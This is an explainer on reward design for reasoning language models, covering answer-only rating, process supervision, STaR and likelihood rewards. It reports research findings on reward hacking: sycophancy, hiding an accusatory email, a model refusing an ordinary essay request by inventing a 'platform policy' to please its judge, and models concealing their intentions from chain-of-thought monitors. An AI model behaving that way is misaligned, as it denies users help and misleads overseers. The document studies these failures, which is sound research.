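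Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found the problem in competition mathematics too, even though open answers are harder to guess. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a rating of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and annotators then sorted the faults in its solutions with correct final answers. In the largest group, with 34 cases, the model used an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In another 22 cases, a bad method happened to give the right number, much as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. In a third group of 21 cases, which they named Miracle Steps, a derivation that was not leading to the answer suddenly continued with the correct result.

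To find out where the Miracle Steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. Some of the problems came from AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random picks would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model had probably memorised some answers in its earlier training and jumped to them when its derivation failed, though they caution that the link between Miracle Steps and memory is only a correlation. Leading models of 2025 made similar errors. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved by faulty reasoning, GPT-5 reached the right answer through wrong reasoning in 4 of 29 cases, and o4-mini did so in 12 of 25.

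Training can still favour sound reasoning, provided that it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved this for GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean rating from each rating and divides by the standard deviation σ. Let p be the share of outputs with sound reasoning, α the success rate of sound reasoning and β that of unsound reasoning. For large groups, the average adjusted ratings are:

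**sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  unsound: −p(α − β)/σ**

If we count working out the answer as sound and guessing as unsound, then p = 0.5, α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and σ ≈ 0.49 in the example, so the two averages are about +0.61 and −0.61.

The proof depends on α being larger than β. If the model is right 95% of the time when it recalls an answer without deriving it, and 90% of the time when it works carefully, the push on working becomes negative, at 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.925) = −0.0125. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, but in the worked example it would narrow, because the answers after a guess improve faster.

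Experiments disagree on whether rating only the answers also improves the reasoning. Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, with an 8-billion-parameter model checking the reasoning. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with answer-only rating solved more problems than it had before that training, for every K up to 1,024. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which used questions that combine images and text, found that answer-only rating raised accuracy but not the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning. That share was 47.4% with answer-only rating and 54.7% with a reward that also ranked the reasoning behind correct answers.

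### What different raters let through

A checker that always judged answers correctly would miss only faulty reasoning behind a right answer, but real checkers are less reliable. A program's tests, for example, may pass code that has the expected outputs written into it. A model that uses its hidden reasoning to find such shortcuts then gets the same rating as one that uses it to solve the task.

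Unlike an oracle, a human rater has opinions and limited time. Suppose a rater would answer 80% of questions correctly and approves any answer that matches their own. A model that works out its answers independently and is right 90% of the time gets approval at most 74% of the time, because both are right in 72% of cases and make the same mistake in up to 2%. A second model uses its hidden reasoning to predict the rater's opinion. If it predicts perfectly, it always gets approval, although it is right only 80% of the time. An oracle would rate the first model higher, but training with this rater favors the second. The rater can't correct for this by reading the second model's reasoning, which would show that it was predicting their opinion, because the reasoning is left out of the rating.

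A learned judge can pick up the same preferences from the people whose choices it was trained to predict, and it adds its own errors. It also scores so many outputs during training that the model has many chances to learn to exploit those errors.

In an early experiment, hidden reasoning changed in this direction. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, studied reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developer did not intend. They first taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long outdated, to write in a scratchpad between tags, and told it that neither a person nor the preference model would see that text. They then trained it for 15 rounds on multiple-choice tasks with flawed scores. The model wrote five outputs for each request, an evaluator that ignored the scratchpad selected the highest-scoring one, and the researchers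 fine-tuned the model on the selected outputs.

The four training tasks rewarded behaviour such as agreeing with the user's opinion, or confirming a character's mistaken belief about an event the character hadn't seen. The researchers then tested the model on four other tasks. In one, it could choose between a good program that failed a faulty test and a useless one written to pass every test. In another, it acted as an email assistant and could hide a message accusing it of wrongdoing from its user. Reward hacking on these held-out tasks became 2.6 times as frequent on average, with increases ranging from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 on the programming task. In its scratchpad, the model also reasoned more often about what the user believed and how its answer would be scored. In one case it noted that the user, a language researcher, had praised the field, predicted that the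 user would agree with a favourable claim about it, and then said that it agreed too.

Every request in the experiment's 15 rounds offered a way to cheat, which made hacking more likely. The experiment also compared the model before and after training, rather than comparing a hidden scratchpad with a rated one, so it can't show that hiding the reasoning caused the change. In a separate supervised experiment, models trained on examples of cheating without a scratchpad still cheated in 25% of held-out cases, compared with 35% for models trained with one. Training on flawed scores can evidently spread bad habits whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

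Later work found that reward hacking generalized similarly in newer models, mostly after supervised training. Models trained on the 1,073 harmless examples in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* also exploited unfamiliar scoring rules. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%, and GPT-4.1 generalized more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems, gpt-oss models readily generalized to new exploits, while Qwen models did so only when asked to hack.

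### Judges that reason

Where no checker exists, a developer can try to improve the judge by letting it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this produces better models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The judges reasoned, but the models in training answered directly, so their outputs contained no reasoning to remove.

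Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge against which they measured the others. It scored about 164,000 answers to everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then practised scoring with reinforcement learning. Each smaller judge then rated answers during up to 1,200 steps of training for three small models, and the gold judge scored those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

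The table shows how closely five of the judges agreed with the gold judge before this training (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when they served as raters.

| Judge | Agreement | The trained models' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
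| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | rise to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | rise to a high level |

All these judges eventually gave their own trained models close to the top score. For the first three, the gold judge disagreed more and more, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking. Using a larger judge without reasoning only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how a judge would perform in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table but produced models that the gold judge rated highly. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring also gave better results than those that wrote about 200 or 43.

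Liu and colleagues then read the highly rated answers. When asked for an essay on personal habits, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, citing a "platform policy". It wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even after several attempts to add warnings to its instructions. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, a score between those of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3.

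The reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's ratings better, but training still produced answers that both kinds of judge wrongly rated highly. The gold judge was also a learned model, and treating its ratings as the truth would have made the result look like a success. Rating only the answer doesn't protect against this, because the fake policy and the self-praise are in the answer. It does stop similar text in the model's reasoning from influencing the judge.

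### Rating the steps instead

The alternative to answer-only rating is process supervision, which scores the steps of the reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes such a rating as a sum over T steps, where each term scores the reasoning so far:

**R(x, z, y) = r₁(x, z₁) + r₂(x, z₁, z₂) + … + r_T(x, z₁, …, z_T)**

Two outputs with the same answer can now get different ratings. In the magnet example, misreading the poles would lower the rating even though the chosen option was correct.

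DeepMind's Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. Feedback on final answers and imitation of human-written solutions led to similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when a model was rewarded only on final answers, 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step, even after a reward model had picked its best ones. With feedback on the steps, the figure was 3.8%. Annotators often disagreed about what counted as a fault. The two figures were 2.1% and 0.5% when counting only faults that both annotators marked, and 22.8% and 7.1% when counting faults that either marked. The starting point also mattered a great deal, since a model that imitated human solutions before training on final answers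 had faulty steps in 3.7% of such solutions, again with a reward model picking them.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. A reward model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. When this model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent exam questions it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to more precise feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning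 that an attempt failed gives little information about where it went wrong.

However, they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They also did not compare visible with hidden reasoning, because the reward model trained on final answers still read the whole solution. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained this way agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the answer labels they had learned from. A rater that reads the reasoning can therefore learn to judge it even when nobody has labelled the steps.

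Mang and colleagues trained a model on ratings of its full solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small reward model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10. The share of AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and soundly argued was 26.7% with answer-only rating and 62.6% with the marking schemes. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attributed to more detailed solutions leaving more room for slips. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, which could have favoured the model trained on its marking schemes, but a comparison with human annotators found no such bias. Even among solutions that got full marks from the reward model, 17.6% reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

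The main argument against process supervision is that it rewards reasoning for looking good to the rater. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that models under too much of this pressure learned to hide their intentions in the chain of thought while still cheating at a significant rate. They suggest that developers may have to accept somewhat worse behaviour or performance to keep reasoning that overseers can read. Branwen argued more generally that a developer can have only two of three things: superhuman ability, a written record of what actually produced the answer, and a record that people can understand. In some chess endgames, the best move follows from an exhaustive search of positions and has no short explanation. If the rater demands one, the model must either play worse or give a simplified story.

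Korbak and colleagues do not rule out process supervision. It might teach models to reason more safely, and it would let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. If it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the reasoning only slightly less informative, they think developers might be right to use it.

Some researchers rate how informative the reasoning is, without prescribing what it should contain. Yu and colleagues, whose models often stopped depending on their reasoning, also tested whether the reasoning was clear enough for someone else to follow. They deleted the final answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work out the answer from the rest, once with the original question and once without. If the two results matched, the reasoning counted as sufficient. When only answers were rated, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding rewards for sufficiency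 and for the answer's dependence on the reasoning improved both without changing accuracy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative reasoning helped readers better predict the models' behaviour. It is still unknown whether such gains last through further training or hold up when a model tries to evade its monitor.

A developer can also ask the model to include a derivation in its answer. The rater then checks the derivation, and the hidden reasoning stays unrated. This suits a maths tutor, whose users need correct steps, but the derivation may not show how the model reached its result.

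### How preferences about reasoning reach a blind reward model

Reasoning can still influence the rating when it is left out of the reward model's input. Korbak and colleagues point out that people who see the chain of thought while comparing outputs may let it affect their choices. Those choices then train a reward model, which can pass that influence on even if it reads only answers.

A rater's penalty for long working can affect a reward model even when the working is left out of the model's input. The impatient rater gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts 0.7 for long working. Suppose a reward model learns to predict these scores from the question and answer alone. Of all right answers, 75% followed long working, so their average score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.475. Only 12.5% of wrong answers did, so their average is −0.7 × 0.125 ≈ −0.09. The reward model still scores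 right answers higher, but by about 0.56 points instead of 1.

When this reward model rates answers in training, worked-out answers score 0.42 on average and guesses score 0.08. The push towards working is about 0.084, down from 0.15 with a rater who never saw the reasoning. The rating still meets the formal definition of answer-only, but almost half of the push is gone. The loss is greater if answers show signs of whether they were worked out or guessed. If worked answers always had a recognisable style, the reward model could apply the whole deduction to that style, and the push would return to −0.025.

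Collecting the original preferences from people who see only answers closes this route, but another remains when developers read the reasoning to learn how a model cheats and then fix the flaw in the checker. The fix changes which reasoning succeeds in the next training run. Korbak and colleagues warn that over many runs this could favour cheating that does not show in the reasoning, because developers fix only the flaws they can find.

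## How does this differ from instruction tuning?

Instruction tuning starts from answers that already exist. The developer pairs each request x with an example answer y\*, which a person or a stronger model has written. Training then makes the model more likely to produce y\* after reading x, by lowering the loss

**−log π(y\*|x)**

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this loss is a sum with one term per token. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The largest corrections therefore go to the tokens the model least expected. A loss mask normally excludes the request's tokens, so the model learns to write responses but not requests, as Lambert explains.

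Most instruction data contains no reasoning. The software puts the answer directly after the request, or after an empty reasoning block, so the loss trains the model to answer immediately. For a reasoning model, π(y\*|x) could also mean the probability of reaching y\* by any reasoning, but this loss doesn't train that.

### Four differences from RLHF

In instruction tuning, the model trains on text, y\*, that comes from someone else. As it learns to predict each token of y\*, it reads the earlier tokens of y\* and never its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In RLHF it gets that practice, because it trains on text it has just written, which contains those mistakes.

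Instruction tuning also compares the model's probabilities with one particular text. If the example is "2 + 2 = 4.", training penalizes any probability the model gives to "The answer is 4." In RLHF, a rater judges the whole answer and can give both versions full marks.

Instruction tuning doesn't use wrong answers unless the examples contain them. They become less likely only because y\* becomes more likely and all the probabilities must add up to 1. RLHF samples wrong answers and directly lowers their probability, but it only works if the samples' ratings differ. If every output for a request gets the same rating, each rating equals the average and the update is zero. Instruction tuning can still teach the model something in that case, since its loss is largest when the model would almost never write y\*.

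A developer who uses RLHF doesn't need examples of good reasoning, because the model's own attempts supply the reasoning. Instruction tuning teaches only what the examples contain, so if they leave out the reasoning, the model can learn to leave it out too. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using example answers that included explanations but no separate reasoning. In several settings, the share of outputs with complete reasoning fell sharply, while accuracy among the outputs that still had it stayed high. The models could still reason well but did so less often, which a test of overall accuracy can miss.

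Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a similar effect in a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They scored its decisions from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives both choices equal weight, although speaking up was right only about 13% of the time. Training on the decision alone raised the model's score from 0.10 to 0.62 when it decided immediately, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.37 when it reasoned first.

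### Demonstrating the reasoning as well

The obvious remedy is to include reasoning z\* in the examples. The loss then has two parts:

**−log π(z\*|x) − log π(y\*|x, z\*)**

*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) uses this loss on outputs from the stronger reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model, tuned on the same mix of data. The developers deleted any reasoning from the examples for the version that answers directly. For the version that reasons, they discarded conversations without reasoning and computed the loss on the last reply and its reasoning.

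This loss weights every token equally, so if the example has 400 tokens of reasoning and 40 of answer, ten elevenths of the terms come from the reasoning. The model also learns to copy a mistake in z\* as readily as a sound step, and a different but equally valid derivation counts as an error.

### The model's own reasoning under a mask

A developer who has example answers but no example reasoning can let the model write z itself, put y\* after it, and mask z:

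**−log π(y\*|x, z), with z drawn from π(z|x)**

This teaches the model to give the example answer after whatever reasoning it writes, but it doesn't favour better reasoning. In the earlier example, where the model works out half of the questions with 90% success and guesses the rest with 30%, the mask again removes the push towards working. The push towards the right answer is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 after working and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 after guessing, compared with 0.045 and 0.105 under an oracle's ratings. With the masked loss, an even larger share of the push therefore goes to correcting answers that follow poor reasoning.

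Mendi and Bent tried a version of this. They kept only the reasoning that had already led their model to the right decision, masked it, and trained on the decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of test cases, unlike the one they had trained on decisions alone, but its decisions were no better than before. They attribute the lack of improvement to the selection, which left only cases the model could already solve. The experiment is good evidence that a mask preserves reasoning, but it shows little about what masked training could do for harder cases.

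Developers can also mask only the part of a text that the model shouldn't imitate. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model on examples that contain a first answer, a critique and, if needed, a revision. If the first answer is wrong, the mask covers it, and the model learns only from the critique and the revision.

### Keeping the samples that worked

Another option is to let the model write both the reasoning and the answer, discard the outputs with wrong answers, and fine-tune on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced this as the Self-Taught Reasoner. It is a form of expert iteration, a loop in which a model imitates the output of a better but slower procedure and then helps to produce the next round of examples. In STaR, the better procedure is the model plus a filter. The loss for one output is

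**−1[y = y\*] · log π(z, y|x)**

where the bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The filter never reads z, so this is an answer-only rating combined with a supervised loss. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, it is also close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. In the example, worked solutions with right answers push the "work it out" logit up by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and lucky guesses push it down by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The sum is 0.15, exactly as in the policy gradient. The wrong answers contribute nothing, whereas in RLHF with a baseline they make a large part of the correction.

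The methods diverge after the first step, because STaR takes many steps on the same set of outputs. Out of 100 outputs, the filter keeps 45 worked solutions and 15 guesses. A model that imitates these outputs works the question out 75% of the time. If neither working nor guessing becomes more accurate, the model's accuracy on new questions rises from 60% to 75%. Working succeeds three times as often as guessing, so each round triples the odds of working the question out, and the share of worked solutions rises to 90% after the second round and 96% after the third.

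Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a now-outdated 6-billion-parameter model, and ten examples of reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, tuning on the answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy and STaR gave 68.8%. Questions the model never answers correctly never enter STaR's training set, so they gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model about 30 times the size that was tuned on the answers alone. But it also trained the model to present reasoning worked out from a known answer as if the reasoning had produced that answer.

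The filter also lets through answers that are right by luck, and some of the reasoning that passed only said that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option had it. Sampling more randomly to get a wider range of attempts led to more right answers from wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written steps degenerated into nonsense.

### Context distillation

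Context distillation trains a model to answer as if it had read some text c that is no longer in its prompt. A teacher, usually a fixed copy of the same model, reads c and the request. The student reads only the request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss as a KL divergence, averaged over requests:

**KL( π_teacher(y|c, x) ‖ π_student(y|x) )**

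*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) shows with an example why ordinary training on c is not enough. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning it on that list instead makes it more likely to write the list, but it won't predict 64 first when the prompt is empty. Context distillation trains the model to respond as if a text were in its prompt, without training it to recite the text. *RoDeL* (2026) still uses this method. A teacher answers questions with a document in its prompt, and a small add-on to the model learns to give the same answers without the document.

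The removed text can also be the model's own reasoning. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) let a teacher write out its steps, then trained the student only on the teacher's final answer y, with the loss −log π(y|x). A small model that had learned to add eight-digit numbers step by step was right 93% of the time with the steps written out. This training raised its accuracy when answering directly from 0% to 95%. In a larger general-purpose model, direct accuracy rose only from 1% to 17%.

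Answer-only rating hides the reasoning from the rater, whereas this method hides it from the model. This method also has no rater, so the student copies the teacher's errors. In the example, a perfect student would answer immediately and be right 60% of the time, which is the teacher's average accuracy across both kinds of reasoning.

### Likelihood rewards

A likelihood reward comes closest to joining the two methods. The model writes its reasoning, the software appends the example answer, and the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to that answer:

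**r(z) = log π(y\*|x, z)**

*GeneralThinker* (2026), for instance, replaces the model's answer with the correct one and computes this number. The method of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, uses the probability rather than its logarithm.

These rewards fail the test that outputs with the same answer must get the same rating, because two pieces of reasoning can lead to the same sampled answer but give the example answer y\* different probabilities. But the rewards involve no judgment of what the reasoning contains, and good reasoning gets a higher reward only because it makes the example answer more likely. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such rewards can shape reasoning that no outside checker evaluates.

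Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive the gradient of the average reward. With a baseline b, it is

**E[(log π(y\*|x, z) − b) · ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y\*|x, z)]**

The term before the plus sign is a policy gradient on the reasoning, and the term after it is the update from the masked loss above. If the model writes no reasoning, the policy gradient disappears, leaving ordinary instruction tuning.

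### The bound

Instruction tuning with hidden reasoning would ideally raise log π(y\*|x), counting every route to the example answer. The average likelihood reward is a lower bound on this quantity:

**E[log π(y\*|x, z)] ≤ log E[π(y\*|x, z)] = log π(y\*|x)**

Jensen's inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logs is never above the log of the average. Suppose a model writes one of two equally likely pieces of reasoning, then gives the example answer with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The bound is (log 0.8 + log 0.2)/2 ≈ −0.92, which is below the true log-probability of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

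The gap of 0.22 is the KL divergence between the distribution of reasoning the model writes and the distribution among outputs that end in the example answer. The model writes the two pieces of reasoning equally often, but 80% of the outputs that end in the example answer contain the better one. The gap is zero when every piece of reasoning the model might write gives the example answer the same probability.

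Tang and colleagues also tighten the bound by sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the example, two samples give an average of −0.80 and four give −0.74. In their experiments on competition mathematics, the tighter bound trained the model better than the simple one.

### Short answers and long answers

The logarithm matters most when answers are long. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.70, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.72, the log-probability improves by 5.6, but the probability stays so close to zero that training can't use the difference. Probability rewards can also work poorly on short answers. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), probability rewards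 matched ordinary right-or-wrong rewards only on data restricted to whole-number answers, where formatting varied less.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. The table shows their results for a Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the example answer. A perfect score is 1, and higher scores are worse.

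| Training | Correct on MATH | Perplexity on MATH | Perplexity on proofs | Tokens of reasoning on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Instruction tuning without reasoning | 14.4% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7% | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |

On the short answers, all three rewards roughly tripled the success of instruction tuning when the model always picked its most likely token, and the differences between them were small. When the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the log-probability reward fell to 34.7%, against 41.4% for each of the other two, but it did better on perplexity. A probability reward hardly distinguishes between giving the right answer a 1% chance and giving it none, whereas the logarithm penalises the second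 case without limit. Training with the logarithm therefore left some probability on every plausible answer.

On the proofs, the model learned nothing from the probability reward, as the arithmetic above suggests. With the log-probability reward, it matched instruction tuning, but only because it almost stopped reasoning. Its reasoning shrank to nine tokens, about five of which were formatting. Without reasoning, only the instruction-tuning part of the gradient formula is left, so the results coincide. The same happened with a Qwen model, and on Alpaca, a set of everyday requests with mostly long answers.

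Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that in the untrained models, longer reasoning on a given question tended to make the example answer less likely, so the policy gradient pushes towards shorter reasoning from the start. Penalties for short reasoning or for drifting from the starting model kept the reasoning but made the predictions worse. They also tried training with the masked loss first, to get the model used to answering after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the predictions only matched those from instruction tuning.

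Tang and colleagues eventually beat instruction tuning on proofs, after training about ten times as long with larger batches. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers but take much more computation to learn. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a long answer gives the model enough room to reason internally while it writes. Perplexity is also a narrow test here, because a theorem can have many good proofs and perplexity measures only how well the model predicts the wording of one.

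### Rewarding thoughts for predicting real text

A reward that needs only a text to predict can use text other than answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) applied this to ordinary web pages before most of the likelihood rewards above existed. The model wrote several short thoughts after every token of a page. Each thought's reward was the log-probability the model gave to the next few real tokens after writing that thought, minus the average for the thoughts at the same place. A policy gradient then made above-average thoughts more likely. Training was more stable when it ignored the below-average ones, which brought the method closer to STaR's filter.

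Thoughts initially made the predictions worse, because the model had never seen text interrupted in this way. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a small network that weights the prediction made after the thought against the one made without it. Most tokens need no thought, and the average improvement was small. The gains came mainly on difficult tokens, where recalling something first helped. In a text on how magnesium reacts with nitrogen, for example, a thought about the starting materials helped the model predict that the next step was to heat the metal.

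After training on mathematical web pages, a 7-billion-parameter model improved its direct answers from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K's school math problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without any training on either task. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The method took a lot of computation because the model wrote many hidden tokens for every visible one.

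*RLP* (2025) uses the idea to pretrain models. It compares the model's next-token prediction after a thought with that of a slowly updated copy that predicts without a thought. If the copy gives the next token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises this to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward.

### Using both

Developers usually combine the two methods, with instruction tuning first. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) describes the usual order as supervised tuning on reasoning and answers, followed by reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning. This order makes sense because a policy gradient can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. In the running example, the push towards working the question out is p(1 − p) × 0.6, where p is how often the model already does so. The push is 0.15 at p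 = 50% and about 0.006 at p = 1%, so demonstrations that raise p from 1% to 50% make it about 25 times as strong.

Demonstrations also teach the format that lets software separate the reasoning from the answer. In *InftyThink+* (2026), a model reasons in several rounds, each starting from a summary of the previous ones. Supervised examples teach this routine before reinforcement learning begins. The model reads the earlier summary as context but isn't trained to predict it. According to Lambert, 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a single domain, but general reasoning models now use far more. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about 300 million tokens of instruction data, and a year later Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of reasoning data.

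RLHF then starts from the habits the model learned from the demonstrations, including their style of reasoning, and it can't correct all of them. Mendi and Bent trained their reasoning model with GRPO, and its score barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.52 with one reward and to 0.55 with another. On many requests where the model was confidently wrong, it made the same decision in every sampled output, so the outputs all got the same rating and the update was zero.

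Other habits, such as the length of the reasoning, change without anyone intending it. Instruction tuning sets this length by example, whereas a rater who reads only the answer puts no direct limit on it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the length of its model's reasoning drifted during training with a judge that never saw the reasoning. It recommends a penalty that applies only when a property like this length leaves a permitted range.

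## Does training this way give better answers?

On everyday requests, models trained to reason before answering, with only their answers rated, have mostly beaten matched models that answer immediately. They usually lead by a few points on benchmarks graded by another language model. The same training has done little to improve mathematics answers when the rater was built for chat.

### Thought Preference Optimization

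*Thinking LLMs* reported the first clean test of this training on general instructions in 2024. Its method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had tuned to answer directly. The researchers had no examples of good thoughts, so they prompted the model to produce some. A generic prompt left the content of the thoughts to the model, while a specific one required a draft response and an evaluation of the draft. When asked which dog breed is smallest, a model trained with the specific prompt listed some toy breeds, drafted an answer naming the Chihuahua, noted that it wasn't certain, and then wrote its final response.

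Training ran for up to four rounds, each with 5,000 new instructions and eight outputs per instruction. DPO trained the model on the outputs whose responses the judge rated best and worst. The judge was either ArmoRM, a reward model, or the Self-Taught Evaluator, a larger model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Outputs in which the software couldn't find the boundary between thought and response went into the training pairs as rejected examples, which taught the model to keep to the format.

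The baseline was the same starting model, trained with the same judge, instructions and loss but without thoughts.

Before any training, asking for thoughts lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.9% to 17.3%, and on Arena-Hard from 20.6% to 14.1%. With the generic prompt, the thinking model trailed the baseline on AlpacaEval after one round of training (32.8% against 37.6%) and led after two (43.0% against 41.1%). The best thinking model eventually reached 52.5%, against 48.4% for the best baseline. With the same judge and instructions, the best results on Arena-Hard were 37.3% with thinking and 33.0% without.

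These two scores come from different rounds. After three rounds, the model scored 52.5% on AlpacaEval and 33.7% on Arena-Hard. A fourth round raised the Arena-Hard score to 37.3% but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 50.8%. The table gives the best round for each set-up and benchmark.

| Judge | Instructions | Thought prompt | AlpacaEval, direct | AlpacaEval, thinking | Arena-Hard, direct | Arena-Hard, thinking |
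|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | synthetic | generic | 43.6% | 47.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% |
| ArmoRM | synthetic | generic | 48.1% | 51.1% | 31.4% | 32.8% |
| ArmoRM | human-written | generic | 48.4% | 50.2% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| ArmoRM | human-written | specific | 48.4% | 52.5% | 33.0% | 37.3% |

With thinking, AlpacaEval scores were 1.8 to 4.1 points higher in all four set-ups, but Arena-Hard scores were higher in two and lower in two. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points from the choice of requests alone. No single result is strong evidence, although the agreement across the four AlpacaEval results is encouraging. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from preference training without thoughts, which raised the direct baseline by 23.5 points. Thinking added another 4.1.

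Some judges favour long answers, and without a correction the baseline's responses grew by about 15% in a single round. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores before choosing the best and worst outputs. Within each group of eight, they measured score and length in standard deviations from the group's mean, written N, and subtracted a share ρ of the length:

**adjusted score = N(score) − ρ · N(length)**

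With ρ = 0.5, a response that scores 1.2 standard deviations above the mean but is one standard deviation longer than average gets an adjusted score of 0.7. It then ranks below a response of average length that scored 0.9.

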